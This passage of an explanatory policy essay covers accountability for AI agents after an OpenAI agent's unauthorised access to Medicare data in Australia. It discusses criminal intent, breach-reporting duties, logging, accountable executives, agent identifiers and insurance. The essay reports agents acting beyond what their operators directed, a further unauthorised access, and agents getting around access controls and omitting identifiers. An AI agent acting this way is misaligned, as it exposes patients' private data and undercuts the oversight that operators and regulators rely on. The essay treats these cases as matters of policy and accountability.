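Criminal law is hard to apply to the case. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove these in a person or company, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator didn't direct or foresee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicts a similar problem in the United States, where most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety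 standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of charges therefore doesn't show that OpenAI acted lawfully.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One suggestion, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions instead of looking for someone who intended the breach.

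The review asked officials to consider a reporting duty but set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Some headlines wrongly suggested that reporting was already compulsory. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### What can records, names and insurance establish?

Logs can show what a system did and in what order, and sometimes what a person saw before approving it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to log agents' actions, monitor them and be able to stop them. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach in August because it had kept records of its agents' runs, but the records didn't limit the damage while nobody was checking them. Logs also can't show whether a doctor was free to refuse her workload. And if a hospital keeps them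 only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, it may have deleted them by the time a patient discovers a missed tumour.

Naming an owner establishes who has to explain what happened. The agency's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends that organisations appoint a named executive to be accountable for the risks of their AI use. An executive who can't delay a launch or stop the system becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Ownership is also less clear when agents from different organisations interact. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes a framework that separates agents under a single authority, agents under several cooperating authorities, and agents in open environments. The framework shows who can apply each control and where nobody currently can.

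Agent identification links an agent's actions to an organisation. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI systems identifiers that other parties can check. A website's owner could then contact the right company instead of waiting, as Services Australia had to, for it to come forward. A digital signature can prove that a request came from a particular company's agent, but an unsigned request could still come from that agent, since an agent that gets around access controls might also leave out its identifier.

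Incident reports establish what a company knew and when it told others, and they let other organisations look for the same fault. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said this had allowed it to report another unauthorised access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, though it is the company's own account. A reporting duty that covered only products on the market could miss cases like the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model.

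Insurance can establish who will pay before anyone has decided who was at fault. An insurer may demand logs or tests before it agrees to cover a system. But insurance depends on claims being mostly unrelated, just as a crowd's accuracy depends on unrelated errors. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €10 million, and the chance of paying more than €20 million is well below 1%. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault would affect them all, the expected cost is still €10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of facing a €1 billion bill. An insurer with €20 million in reserve could pay only 2% of that bill, and most of the injured patients would have to seek compensation from the hospitals or the developer.
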